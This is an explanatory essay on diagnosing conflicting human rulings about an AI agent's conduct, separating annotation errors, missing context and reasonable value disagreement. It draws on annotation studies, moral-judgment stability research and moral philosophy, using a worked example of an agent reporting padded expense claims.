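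Conversely, a judge may withdraw a sound ruling under social pressure. Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the names to reduce this pressure, but an annotator who sees two explanations for neutral and one for contradiction can still tell that neutral has more support. Annotator 2 may have been swayed by the argument about the lowest price or by seeing that two people preferred neutral. A curator could separate the two influences by first asking judges to rule again alone, then showing them the others' reasons, with each reason listed once however many people gave it.

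Ambiguous items offer a partial check on whether the surviving disagreements are valid. Chew and colleagues found that annotators had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus label on these items. This is unsurprising because ambiguity was itself measured from patterns in the annotations. But when annotators reviewed their own departures from the consensus, their odds of rejecting them were about a third lower on ambiguous items, so they more often still thought their reading made sense.

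Chew and colleagues also found that certain annotators tended to approve or reject each other's explanations, even after allowing for how strict each annotator was. They treat this as evidence of valid variation but not proof, because two people can agree consistently when they share a bad shortcut or learned from the same examples. Part of the pattern may also come from people favouring their own work, since the analysis included annotators' judgments of their own explanations.

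### Giving the same judge the same case twice

A simpler test is to give the judge the same case again with no new information. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes this test-retest method as the standard way to measure whether annotators are consistent with themselves, though it takes time and money. If a judge approves of a report in March and condemns the same report in April, something changed in the judge, since the case and the person ruling on it are the same.

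People reverse their moral rulings fairly often. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. About a week later, they judged the same dilemmas again with only the characters' names changed. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% reversed their judgment about whether the character should act.

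Reasoned changes of mind explained few of these reversals. Participants who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of them. A considered change should also usually last, but when 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had already reversed a ruling were more likely to reverse again.

But a reversal isn't always a sign of carelessness. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices over as many as ten sessions. In the larger study, 52 participants answered the easy comparisons the same way at least 99% of the time, but departed from their own usual choice on the controversial ones 12% to 14% of the time. These departures took longer than their usual answers, and were most common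 when participants' other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Participants could change each answer after giving it but did so in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental answers were probably rare.

A judge who finds the considerations evenly balanced may rule either way without misunderstanding anything. Recording that judge as undecided would be better than picking one ruling and calling the other an error.

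Some reversals also reflect a real change of view. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney comparisons with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. These participants may have become tired or worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell which explanation is right.

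Retesting can show that a disagreement between two judges did not reflect stable points of view. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores.

### Separating passing moods from settled differences

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation between judgments of the same case into three parts. *Level noise* comes from some judges being more lenient than others on average. *Stable pattern noise* comes from judges reacting differently to particular features of a case, and *occasion noise* from the same judge varying from one time to another. If each is a standard deviation, then

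system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise².

Suppose two judges score an agent's conduct from 0 to 100. Each judge scores a report based on receipts and a report based on a private message, then scores both again on a second occasion.

| Judge | Receipts | Private message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84, 76 | 54, 46 | 65 |
| B | 54, 46 | 44, 36 | 45 |

The overall average is 55 and each judge's average is 10 points from it, so squared level noise is 100. If the judges differed only in leniency, A's averages for the two reports would be 75 and 55. They are actually 80 and 50, because the private message lowers A's score more than B's. Each judge's average for a report is 5 points from what it would be if only leniency differed, which adds 25. Every score is 4 points from that judge's own average for the report, which adds 16. The total is 141, and its square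 root, the system noise, is about 12 points.

Nobody can calculate how much of a disagreement comes from day-to-day variation in each judge's rulings unless the same judges rule on the same case more than once. Econlib's discussion of the book mentions a 1977 survey in which 47 court judges recommended sentences for the same burglary that ranged from thirty days to five years. Each judge made only one recommendation, so the range doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from day-to-day variation.

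In the example, only 16 of the 141 comes from judges disagreeing with themselves. The other 125 would remain however often the judges repeated the exercise, and might reflect values or fixed biases. For example, Judge A may care more about privacy, or may wrongly believe that the agent broke into the employee's account.

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, object to calling such stable patterns noise. Researchers in their tradition call them a person's "judgment policy", which reflects goals, values, training and experience. Doherty and colleagues argue that differences in policy deserve careful examination because they often reflect honest differences of opinion. This is a good reason not to average the differences away, but a policy can still be unsound, since training and experience can also instil bad habits.

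A curator could show judges the patterns in their rulings. Doherty and colleagues report that even experts have trouble describing their policies accurately, but people may be better at recognising them. In one study, accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers, and researchers calculated how much weight each student gave to 19 features. Eleven students later tried to pick out their own weights from those of all 40 participants, and seven succeeded. A judge who learns that they condemn reports with photographed receipts unusually often might disown that habit, but might defend a similar pattern involving private messages.

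### Checking the conditions of a ruling

A curator who can't question the judge again but knows how the ruling came about can check it against conditions that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951 for moral judgments worth relying on. He called these *considered judgments*. The judge must have ordinary intelligence and knowledge of the world, know the facts of the case, and be willing to reason about it. The judge should also have looked into the case carefully, feel certain of the answer, and have nothing to gain or fear from giving it. Rawls later also excluded judgments people make while upset.

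A curator can apply these conditions without knowing the right answer because they don't depend on what the judge decides. The curator can check whether the judge opened the whole log, works with the employee who padded the claim, or was recently the subject of a similar report. Annotators also have an interest in the outcome if they are paid according to how often they agree with the majority. A ruling that fails one of these checks may still be right, so failure is a reason to seek a second ruling rather than to delete the first.

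Rawls also included only judgments on which competent judges agree, as O'Neil explains in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*. That is reasonable when looking for firm data from which to derive moral principles, but in a case base it would discard both sides of any conflict between competent judges, including the value disagreements that should be tolerated. A curator can use Rawls's conditions on the judge's circumstances to assess which of two conflicting rulings is more likely to be a mistake, but has to drop the requirement that judges agree.

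### Letting the judges argue

Judges can also look for each other's mistakes. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers who had given different answers to a question and let them argue in a chat window. In one task, the workers decided whether a sentence implied that someone had lived in a certain place. The rules were easy to misapply because a national official counted as living in her country, but a city official did not count as living in her city.

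Discussion raised the workers' average accuracy on 23 difficult questions by 16.7 percentage points. An earlier method, which showed workers a single written counterargument and let them reconsider, raised it by 6.8 points. In a word puzzle with many possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%, although this test involved only 12 workers and seven puzzles.

The transcripts show why workers changed their answers. In the task about where people lived, 79% of changes came from a worker being convinced by an argument, 18% from learning about the rules and 3% from agreeing on what a concept meant. In the word puzzle, agreeing on meaning accounted for 28%. Discussion can therefore correct faulty inferences and misapplied instructions, and reveal that two people were using a word differently. But a discussion about where someone lived took almost four minutes of worker time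 on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counterargument and reconsidering.

Chen and colleagues already had the answers, so they could tell that the workers had moved towards the truth. They had chosen puzzles with one best answer, and paid a bonus to workers whose final answer was correct. Without an answer key, two judges who converge on a mistake look the same as two who converge on the truth. A judge's reason for changing a ruling is better evidence than the change itself. A judge who says "I hadn't noticed that only the manager received it" has identified a mistake that anyone can check against the log, whereas one who says "fine, let's go with yours" may only be tired of arguing.

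### From sentences to conduct

Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect their procedure to work for other tasks, but say they can't be sure without trying it. Others have since adapted it for language models in *EVADE* (2025), but that study also concerns language inference. Rulings on conduct differ in ways that affect the test. The VariErr annotators had the whole text and could choose several labels, while someone ruling on an agent often has an incomplete log and may have to choose between approving and condemning.

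The question that the annotators answered, whether an explanation makes sense for its label, is also ambiguous in ethics. Two judges may both approve of the agent's report because they think honesty about money matters more than loyalty to a colleague. Asked whether "it exposed a colleague" makes sense as a reason to condemn the report, one might answer "yes" because the reason is sensible, though outweighed, and the other might answer "no" because it is outweighed. Their answers would differ even though they agree about everything, including how much loyalty matters.

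A curator could avoid this by asking whether each explanation's factual claims are true, whether they count for or against the agent at all, and whether they are enough to settle the case. The first question would catch a misread address. If the judge accepts that correction but still condemns the report, further discussion would test the judge's values rather than their reading of the log.

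## How can an unnoticed difference between cases be found?

Questioning the judges can reveal what each read and meant, but it may miss a fact that neither thought to mention. In the original conflict over the expense claims, the judges were also ruling on different agents at different firms. Before attributing the conflict to the judges' values, a curator should check whether they would still disagree if both ruled on the same case.

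### Exchanging the cases

The simplest check is to give each judge the other's case. One judge approved of the report at the first firm, and the other condemned the report at the second. Each could approve or condemn the report in the other's case, so there are four possible results.

| Approving judge on the second firm's case | Condemning judge on the first firm's case | What the result suggests |
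|---|---|---|
| Condemns | Approves | The cases differ, because both judges approve of the first report and condemn the second |
| Approves | Condemns | The judges differ, because one approves of both reports and the other condemns both |
| Approves | Approves | The condemning judge responds to something in the second case that the other judge ignores |
| Condemns | Condemns | The approving judge responds to something in the first case that the other judge ignores |

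If both judges change their answer with the case, the curator knows that some difference between the cases matters, but not which one. If both approve of the first report and only one condemns the second, the condemning judge has no general objection to reporting a colleague. Something about the second case must have mattered to that judge, and the other judge either overlooked it or thought it unimportant.

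The exchange can't show whether a ruling comes from an error or from the judge's values. A judge whose email program cuts off long addresses will condemn both reports, and so will a judge who puts loyalty to coworkers first.

Exchanging the logs can also give the wrong answer when a fact is missing from both. Suppose the approving judge works at the first firm and knows that it has a written duty to report. This judge may read the second log, assume that the other firm has the same policy, and approve again. The condemning judge has never heard of such a policy and condemns both reports. The judges seem to differ, although the real difference is between the firms. The exchange did not reveal this because neither log recorded the policy that the approving judge knew about.

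Chance can also affect the results, since people sometimes reverse their own rulings. If two judges have different standards, but each has a 10% chance of ruling against their own standard on the new case, they will produce one of the two mixed results 18% of the time. A judge who has just approved of one report may also approve of the next to seem consistent. The curator can reduce both problems by giving the two cases to several more judges and reversing the order for half of them.

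All of this requires the company to record who gave each ruling and what they saw. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) examines three datasets and concludes that different kinds of disagreement are hard to recover once researchers have merged the labels. Keeping only the vote shares isn't enough, because very different sets of annotations can produce the same shares.

### Unsure judges and opposed judges

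When judges split evenly between approval and condemnation, they may firmly oppose each other or they may all be unsure. The difference matters because a judge who lacks an important fact will often be unsure. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separated the two situations by asking annotators for a range of acceptable ratings for each item instead of a single number. Wide ranges indicate *ambiguity*, meaning that individual annotators are unsure, while narrow ranges in different places indicate *disagreement* between annotators who are each fairly sure.

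If annotator i accepts ratings from lᵢ to uᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores for an item with N annotators are

ambiguity = (1/N) Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

disagreement = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [overlapᵢⱼ / (uᵢ − lᵢ) − (uⱼ − lⱼ)]

where overlapᵢⱼ is the length of the stretch that both i and j accept. The fraction is the share of i's range that j also accepts. Wide ranges tend to overlap wherever they are, so the formula subtracts the share that Chen and Zhang would expect if j's range were in a random place, which equals its width. A negative score means that the annotators agree more than chance would predict.

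Suppose two judges rate how acceptable an agent's report was.

| Ranges the judges accept | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.8 and 0.3–0.9 | 0.60 | −0.23 |
| 0.1–0.2 and 0.8–0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1–0.4 and 0.6–0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first pair of judges are unsure but compatible, and the second pair are sure and opposed. The third pair get a higher disagreement score than the second, even though they are less sure and their ranges are closer together. This is a weakness of the formula. Once two ranges stop overlapping, the score depends only on their widths and not on the distance between them. A curator should therefore look at the ranges before deciding how strongly the judges are opposed.

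Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks with 50 items each. Crowdworkers rated how similar two words were in one task and how toxic a Wikipedia discussion comment was in the other. Some workers saw only the items. Others also saw context, which was a sentence using each word or the comment being replied to. A third set received guidelines that another group had written after discussing their disagreements. Under one guideline, statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. Each item received five ratings in each condition.

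| Task | Effect of context on ambiguity, most ambiguous tenth | Effect of guidelines on disagreement, most disputed tenth | Effect of context on disagreement, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | −21.4% | −22.2% | +2.06% |
| Toxicity | −25.7% | −11.2% | +3.54% |

A tenth of the items is only five per task, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But this should have lowered the scores whichever remedy the workers received, and only the matching remedy produced a statistically significant drop. This is fairly good evidence that unsure judges and opposed judges need different kinds of help.

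The effect of the guidelines should be interpreted more cautiously for moral rulings, because judges might follow a guideline to disregard loyalty to coworkers while still believing it matters.

The small increases in disagreement when everyone received context were not statistically significant by the researchers' standard. Chen and Zhang plausibly suggest that context made it clearer what the toxic comments meant, and so exposed differences over what toxicity is. The same could happen if a company told all its judges that the firm had a written duty to report. Some who had been unsure might now be certain that the agent was right, and others certain that no firm should impose such a duty.

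Context can also make a case more ambiguous. The pair "bank, money" seemed easy to workers until they saw the sentence "He sat on the bank of the river". Chen and Zhang consider the added ambiguity desirable, because the workers had been sure only while they assumed the wrong meaning of "bank".

They also simulated a combined procedure that added context to the most ambiguous tenth of items and guidelines to the most disputed tenth, except for items that had already received context. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell on both tasks. However, at least 80% of the items received neither, and with these included, the overall gain was not statistically significant. They dealt with ambiguity first because earlier research had found that discussion can fail when context is missing. This is a good reason to look for missing facts in conflicting rulings on AI before asking judges to argue about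 values.

### Does disagreement shrink when judges learn more?

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Giving raters more context, expertise and time should reduce unintended disagreement but leave disagreement from different beliefs and opinions unchanged. The toxicity ratings suggest this is a little too simple, because disagreement from beliefs and opinions may grow when new facts remove the uncertainty that was hiding it.

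Context may also affect people less than one might hope. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had people and language models choose the better of two AI answers to vague questions, such as whether coffee is good for you. Some evaluators saw only the question and the answers. Others also saw follow-up questions and the user's replies, which might mention, for instance, that the user had hypertension.

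When only the evaluators received context and the answers stayed the same, agreement among people rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points across three pairs of AI systems, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Agreement among language models rose by about 8 to 11 points, and every increase was significant. Context did not change which system people preferred in any pair. It changed the language models' preference in all three, although one pair had been almost tied. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the models may have checked more systematically whether each answer met the user's stated needs. A company that uses language models to test the effect of adding a missing fact could therefore overestimate how much that fact would matter to human judges.

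The follow-up exchanges were also invented, so the experiment measured how evaluators respond to new facts, not whether they originally disagreed because they had assumed different facts. To find that out, a curator should, before mentioning any policy, ask each judge what they assumed about the firm. If one judge assumed a duty to report and the other assumed none, that difference is a likely source of the conflict.

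### Searching for the missing fact

Judges can often name the relevant fact if someone asks what would have changed their minds. According to Caputo, the legal experts who helped build the early case repository discussed what would have changed their minds and why they preferred one AI response to another.

The curator can then vary that fact and ask for new rulings. Feng and colleagues, for example, used a language model to write three new versions of the mobile game company's question. The advertisers collected no data in one version, collected data separately in another, and shared their data with the company in the third. Graded versions like these can show at what point a ruling changes. But the model also changed the wording of the question. The original asked what the company's legal strategy should include, while all three new versions specifically mentioned privacy law, advertising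 rules and user consent. People might respond to that hint rather than to what the advertisers did.

A control case helps catch such side effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes an instruction for producing one by changing exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the time of day, and no more than a tenth of the text. If rewriting a sunny day as a rainy one reverses as many rulings as adding a duty to report, the curator has no evidence that the duty mattered. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same principle to AI models by checking whether they identify substantially the same relevant facts after changes that should make no moral difference.

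Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in a single respect to find out whether it matters. James Rachels, for example, challenged the view that killing is worse than letting someone die by comparing two cases that differed only in that respect. *The Significance of Value Additivity* describes this style of argument as pervasive but controversial. A well-known weakness of varying one fact at a time is that it can miss interactions between facts, like the one between heat and rain in Prakken's jogging example. A written duty to report might matter to judges only when the sum is large, so adding it to a case about $180 would change no rulings. The curator could test combinations, but five facts that are each present or absent produce 32 versions, compared with six if the curator starts from one version and changes one fact at a time.

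Asking the right questions can narrow the search for an unnoticed difference. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to ask questions whose possible answers would lead to different moral judgments. If someone says they offered a person a cup of coffee, asking who the person was is much more useful than asking when it happened, because the person might be a colleague or a toddler.

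During training, a second model generated two answers to each question, one that supported the usual judgment and one that weakened it. Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgments, then estimated how likely the action was to be "bad", "ok" or "good" given each answer. The reward for the question increased with the difference between these two sets of probabilities, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the sets are identical.

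People then tried to think of two answers to each question, one that would support their own judgment and one that would reverse it. They thought of both 44% of the time, compared with 37% for simple "why" questions. The first two questions about a situation usually revealed the most important missing context, so a curator may not need a long interview.

Choosing questions only by their effect on a model would be risky. One alternative to ClarifyDelphi generated many questions and picked the one whose imagined answers moved Delphi's probabilities furthest apart. Answers to its questions reversed Delphi's judgment 33% of the time, against 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but people could think of both kinds of answer only 35% of the time. Consulting several people also helps. When five crowdworkers each wrote a question about each situation, two or more wrote exactly the same one in only 10% of situations.

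A language model can also generate candidate facts directly. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) describes a method for generating contexts that make an action more or less acceptable, with a reason for each. From these reasons, the curator can see how each fact is supposed to affect the judgment.

How much a curator can rely on models to find such differences has changed quickly. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) hid morally relevant facts among irrelevant details in 12 stories. Raters judged three of the six models to be worse than ordinary people at picking out the relevant facts. The models faced a harder comparison because the human answers were the best of several for each story, and all six models are now old. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) finds that models match or exceed human experts at the same kind of task, and that vague or incomplete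 marking criteria can distort the models' scores.

A model that notices a gap may still not ask about it. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to classify it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering it. Giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question is ambiguous. An AI that reads a long log may therefore need an instruction to list what the log leaves out before it explains a conflict.

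Someone must also be able to answer the questions. Chen and Zhang suggest that in online moderation, a committee could say what information would resolve an ambiguous case, and separate investigators could then search logs and other records for it. An investigator of the expense claims could ask both firms for their reporting policies.

### Testing a proposed distinction

Suppose the investigator learns that only the first firm has a written duty to report, and the curator proposes this as the distinction between the cases. This difference might be the real reason the rulings conflict, or just a convenient explanation.

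The proposed distinction must first be a relevant difference in Prakken's sense. The duty to report passes this test because it favours approval and is present only in the case where the judge approved.

The curator should then check whether another fact makes up for the difference. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) give an example in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*. In a precedent, a court found that a company had kept its information secret, because it had taken security measures. In an imagined later case, a company took security measures but also disclosed its information to outsiders. The disclosure weakens its position, but the company had restricted what the outsiders could disclose, and a court would have to decide whether that restriction was enough to make up for the difference.

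A fact can also substitute for one that is missing. If the second firm had no written policy but had told its agent to flag any irregularity, that instruction might have the same effect as the duty. The duty would then no longer explain why one judge approved and the other condemned. Similarly, if the proposed distinction were the second agent's reliance on a private message, the employee's earlier consent to monitoring might make that distinction irrelevant.

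A difference chosen only because it would explain the conflict can pass both checks. Suppose the padded amount was $180 at the first firm and $150 at the second. The smaller sum weakens the case for reporting, and perhaps nothing else in the second case offsets that, but the $30 may not have mattered to either judge.

Asking the judges whether a difference mattered will not always help, because people can adopt a principle after reaching a verdict for other reasons. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the dilemmas affected all the groups' verdicts to a similar degree. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Some of them had apparently accepted a principle because it fitted verdicts that the order had influenced. A follow-up,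 *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, found order effects just as large among participants who said they had a stable opinion on the issue before the experiment. A judge who sincerely cites the duty to report may likewise have thought of it only when someone asked for a reason.

New cases provide a better test, because an explanation invented to fit two old rulings may not predict new ones. The curator should write down the proposed distinction in advance and recruit judges who have seen neither original case. Each judge rules on one version of a new log, chosen at random, that either mentions a duty to report or doesn't. If 16 of 20 judges approve when there is a duty and only 8 of 20 approve when there isn't, the duty probably matters. If the versions instead differ by $30 in the claim and get 12 and 11 approvals, the curator can drop that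 explanation. Because each judge sees only one version, they can't compare versions to work out which fact is being tested and adjust their ruling to fit.

The curator must choose a distinction before collecting the rulings used to test it. If none of 20 candidate facts matters, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to matter by accident, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. A fact found by trying many candidates therefore needs to be tested again on new cases.

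A distinction that predicts new rulings may still not explain the original conflict. For example, most judges may care about a duty to report, but the judge who condemned the second agent may have done so only because of a misread address. The curator should therefore ask the judge who approved the first agent to rule on that case without the duty, and the judge who condemned the second agent to rule on that case with it. If both reverse their rulings, the duty very likely explains the conflict, and the curator can record the distinction. If only one does, the duty is at most part of the explanation. If neither does, the duty matters to other people but not to these two, and their conflict still needs an explanation.

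## When is the remaining disagreement a reasonable difference in values?

Suppose both judges of the expense claims have ruled on the same log. They know that only the manager received the message and that the firm has no policy on reporting, and they still disagree however the other facts are changed. One approves of the report because honesty about the firm's money comes first, and the other condemns it out of loyalty to coworkers. The disagreement appears to be about values, but only because the curator has so far found no other explanation. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask whether any moral disagreement would remain once people had nothing left to learn.

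### Explaining a disagreement away

A moral disagreement is *fundamental* if it would persist even among people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts, reasoned soundly and were impartial. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls such disagreements "radical" and describes these ideal conditions as the best that human inquirers could hope for. Since nobody can put two judges in those conditions, philosophers look for a *defusing explanation*, which traces a disagreement to something that ideal conditions would remove.

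| Source of the disagreement | Example from ethics | Example from the expense claims |
|---|---|---|
| Different non-moral beliefs | People differ over the death penalty because they disagree about its effects | One judge expects a dismissal, the other a quiet word |
| Self-interest | People's views on distributing wealth follow their class interests | The condemning judge has padded claims too |
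| Too little reflection | Someone has never compared their verdicts with their principles | The judge has not considered who pays for padded claims |
| Different circumstances | Polygamy may suit the conditions of one society and not another | Only one firm has a duty to report |
| Different meanings | People use "good" for different properties | The judges mean different things by "spying" |

When two people are judging different circumstances or mean different things by the same words, their disagreement is only apparent, and both may be right about what they are judging. In the other explanations, the disagreement is real but results from a shortcoming in at least one of them. A curator who has searched for errors and context differences has already checked most of these explanations.

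Philosophers disagree about how much disagreement these explanations can remove. *Moral realists*, who believe in objective moral truths, have usually expected these explanations to remove a great deal. According to Smyth (2021), virtually every prominent realist who has written on the problem attributes many moral disagreements to different beliefs about non-moral facts. The philosopher Richard Boyd predicted that agreement about those facts would eliminate almost all disagreement over ordinary moral issues. If he is right, a case base should contain very few value disagreements, and most apparent ones are errors or context differences that nobody has traced yet.

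### The search for a fundamental disagreement

In a 1939 essay on ethical relativity, the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker used the idea of "situational meaning" to explain why some apparent disagreements in values may not be real. An act that looks the same from outside can mean different things in different settings, so people who seem to disagree about it may be judging different situations. At one firm, a message to the manager about a wrong figure may be routine bookkeeping, while at another everyone would take it as an accusation. Judges from the two firms could share all their values, agree on every line of the log and still give opposite rulings.

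The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to know whether any disagreement could not be explained this way. Anthropologists had described many unfamiliar moral codes, but they seldom recorded how far the differences came from religious or other factual beliefs. Brandt therefore did his own study of the Hopi people of the American Southwest, published in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes one of his examples. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected.

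Brandt looked for a belief that would make this practice seem harmless to the Hopi. His informants did not believe that animals feel no pain, or that animals are rewarded in the afterlife for suffering. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude". A curator could do the same by listing the beliefs that would lead the approving judge to condemn the report, such as a belief that the employee would lose their job over $180, and asking whether the condemning judge holds any of them.

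Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1997 that fieldwork may never establish that two groups differ in values. She reasoned that everything people say and do has a meaning particular to their culture, so an observer can't be certain that both groups are judging the same thing. The encyclopedia entry replies that careful observation and interviews can justify some confidence. It adds that if they can't, realists can't use fieldwork either to show that disagreements would disappear.

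That is a fair answer in a debate about realism, because it favors neither side. It is less useful to a curator, who needs a diagnosis, because it would leave every conflict between judges from different cultures unexplained. But a curator is usually better placed than Brandt was, because both judges can read the same log and the curator can ask them to describe what the agent did before asking whether it was right. If one writes "it corrected a figure" and the other "it informed on a colleague", they may not be judging the same act.

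### Insults and honour

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that some disagreement within the United States is hard to explain away. They relied on the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research into the "culture of honour" among white people in the American South, in which a man who lets an insult pass may lose his reputation for strength. Nisbett and Cohen traced this culture to settlers from herding regions of Britain. Animals are easy to steal, and where the state was too weak to punish thieves, a reputation for violent retaliation protected a family's livestock. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) describes this account of its origins as influential but speculative. The evidence that the regions differ today is more direct.

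Nisbett and Cohen sent employers across the United States a letter from a fictional job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In the other, he had stolen a vehicle when he needed money for his family. In the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.

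In a laboratory study, an accomplice of the researchers bumped into and insulted white male students from the South and the North. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85% in the southerners. It rose by about 35% in the northerners, no more than in students who weren't insulted.

The encyclopedia entry on moral psychology defends the conclusion of Doris and Plakias by checking each ideal condition. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation, since the employers were excusing a stranger from Michigan. Northerners and southerners would presumably agree about what happened in the bar. Nobody has evidence that southerners reason less well, and valuing honour can't itself count as evidence, because that would assume they are wrong to value it. Different circumstances don't seem to explain the attitude either, now that herding is rare and the South has a working police force.

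Fraser and Hauser objected in 2010 that people in the two regions may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of the same violence. They preferred the example of a rural Mayan community in Mexico, whose members judged harmful actions no worse than failures to act that caused the same harm. Urban Mayans nearby and Western internet users judged the actions substantially worse. The objection may matter less for rulings on AI, because a judge often has to either approve or condemn, and two judges who disapprove of a report to slightly different degrees can give opposite rulings.

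A more serious problem is that nobody asked the employers to think again. The philosopher David Brink considers it a shortcoming not to reflect systematically on one's moral beliefs, and some employers might have changed their minds after comparing their sympathy for the killer with their other principles. Doris and his co-authors describe their conclusion as tentative. Their evidence makes it likely that people can agree on the facts and differ about violence, but we can only guess whether they would still differ after the best possible discussion.

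### Why competent people reach different answers

Political philosophers need to explain moral disagreement because people who may never agree have to live under the same laws. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) attributed much of this disagreement to the *burdens of judgment*, the hazards people face even when they reason conscientiously. Sudarshan (2023) lists six of these burdens in *Reasonable Disagreement and Metalinguistic Negotiation*.

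The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree that a consideration matters but give it different weight. Concepts such as privacy are vague in hard cases. Experience also affects how people weigh evidence and values, so a judge who once lost a job over a false accusation may react to the agent's report differently from one whose employer collapsed because of fraud. Considerations of different kinds, such as a sum of money and a friendship, are hard to compare. No institution can make room for every value, and a firm that insists on perfect accounts will probably leave less to colleagues' discretion.

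Sudarshan gives the example of Barry and Nora, who disagree about abortion in the first trimester. Barry grew up among poor single mothers and thinks that respect for women's bodily autonomy outweighs the value of human life in a foetus. Nora grew up among poor women who were pressured to have abortions, and she ranks the same two values the other way round. They could disagree in this way without either making a mistake about the facts or in their reasoning.

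A disagreement can be reasonable in Rawls's sense without being about values. Two careful accountants may reasonably disagree about whether an inflated claim was fraud or a typing error because the evidence is mixed, but an investigation could settle the matter. A judge can also disagree with others purely about values and be unreasonable, for instance by holding that expense rules apply to everyone except the judge's friends. A curator therefore has to establish both that a conflict comes from values and that the values on each side are reasonable.

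Sudarshan requires the people who disagree to have only a minimal capacity for rational judgment and for sincerely making judgments that they think others could agree to. They don't have to be equally well informed or equally good at reasoning. His definition also leaves open whether the question they disagree about has a right answer.

### Does one of the judges have to be wrong?

Two moral realists, Enoch and Russ Shafer-Landau, argue that a disagreement can persist even when there is a right answer. Enoch's *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* examines several arguments from disagreement against realism and tentatively concludes that disagreement is not the terrible problem that people often think it is. He suspects that the opposite view appeals to people partly because they confuse different arguments with each other. Shafer-Landau points out that philosophers also disagree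 persistently about free will and the nature of numbers, and he finds it implausible that those questions have no answers.

If two competent judges still disagree about the agent's report, at least three things could be true.

| Possibility | Reason to tolerate both rulings | What further discussion could do |
|---|---|---|
| No single answer is right | There is no correct ruling to put in their place | Show that the question has an answer after all |
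| One answer is right, but nobody can know which | Nobody has good grounds for overriding either judge | Explain the conflict but not settle it |
| One answer is right, but a competent judge can miss it | The mistaken judge has done all that others can fairly demand | Persuade the judge who is mistaken |

Moral realists can accept that some moral questions have no single right answer, because the relevant concepts are vague or the values can't be measured on a common scale. But competent people should notice when a question is like this and stop insisting on an answer. The fiercest moral disputes are between people who are sure of themselves, so confident disagreement is weak evidence that a question has no single right answer. Hesitation is better evidence. For example, the people choosing between kidney patients reversed their choices mostly when the two patients had nearly equal claims.

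Realists are more reluctant to say that moral truths are unknowable. Shafer-Landau says that a realism on which we could never know any moral facts would have "about zero appeal". Realists can still accept that some moral truths are unknowable, provided that people can know other moral truths in good conditions.

We can tolerate disagreement without doubting that a right answer exists or that people can find it. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* reports the philosopher Charles Larmore's view that the burdens of judgment support liberal politics without relying on scepticism or on the theory that there are many separate ultimate values. A judge who is certain that honesty about money comes first can still see how a careful person might miss this, and accept that person's ruling as reasonable.

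Sarah McGrath argues that, even when conditions are far from ideal, you don't know that a moral claim is true if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. If both judges have passed the same checks for misreading and inattention, the curator has no more reason to suspect one than the other, and so should not be confident enough to correct either. Philosophers who favour "steadfastness" reply that people may sometimes keep their beliefs when an equally competent person disagrees.

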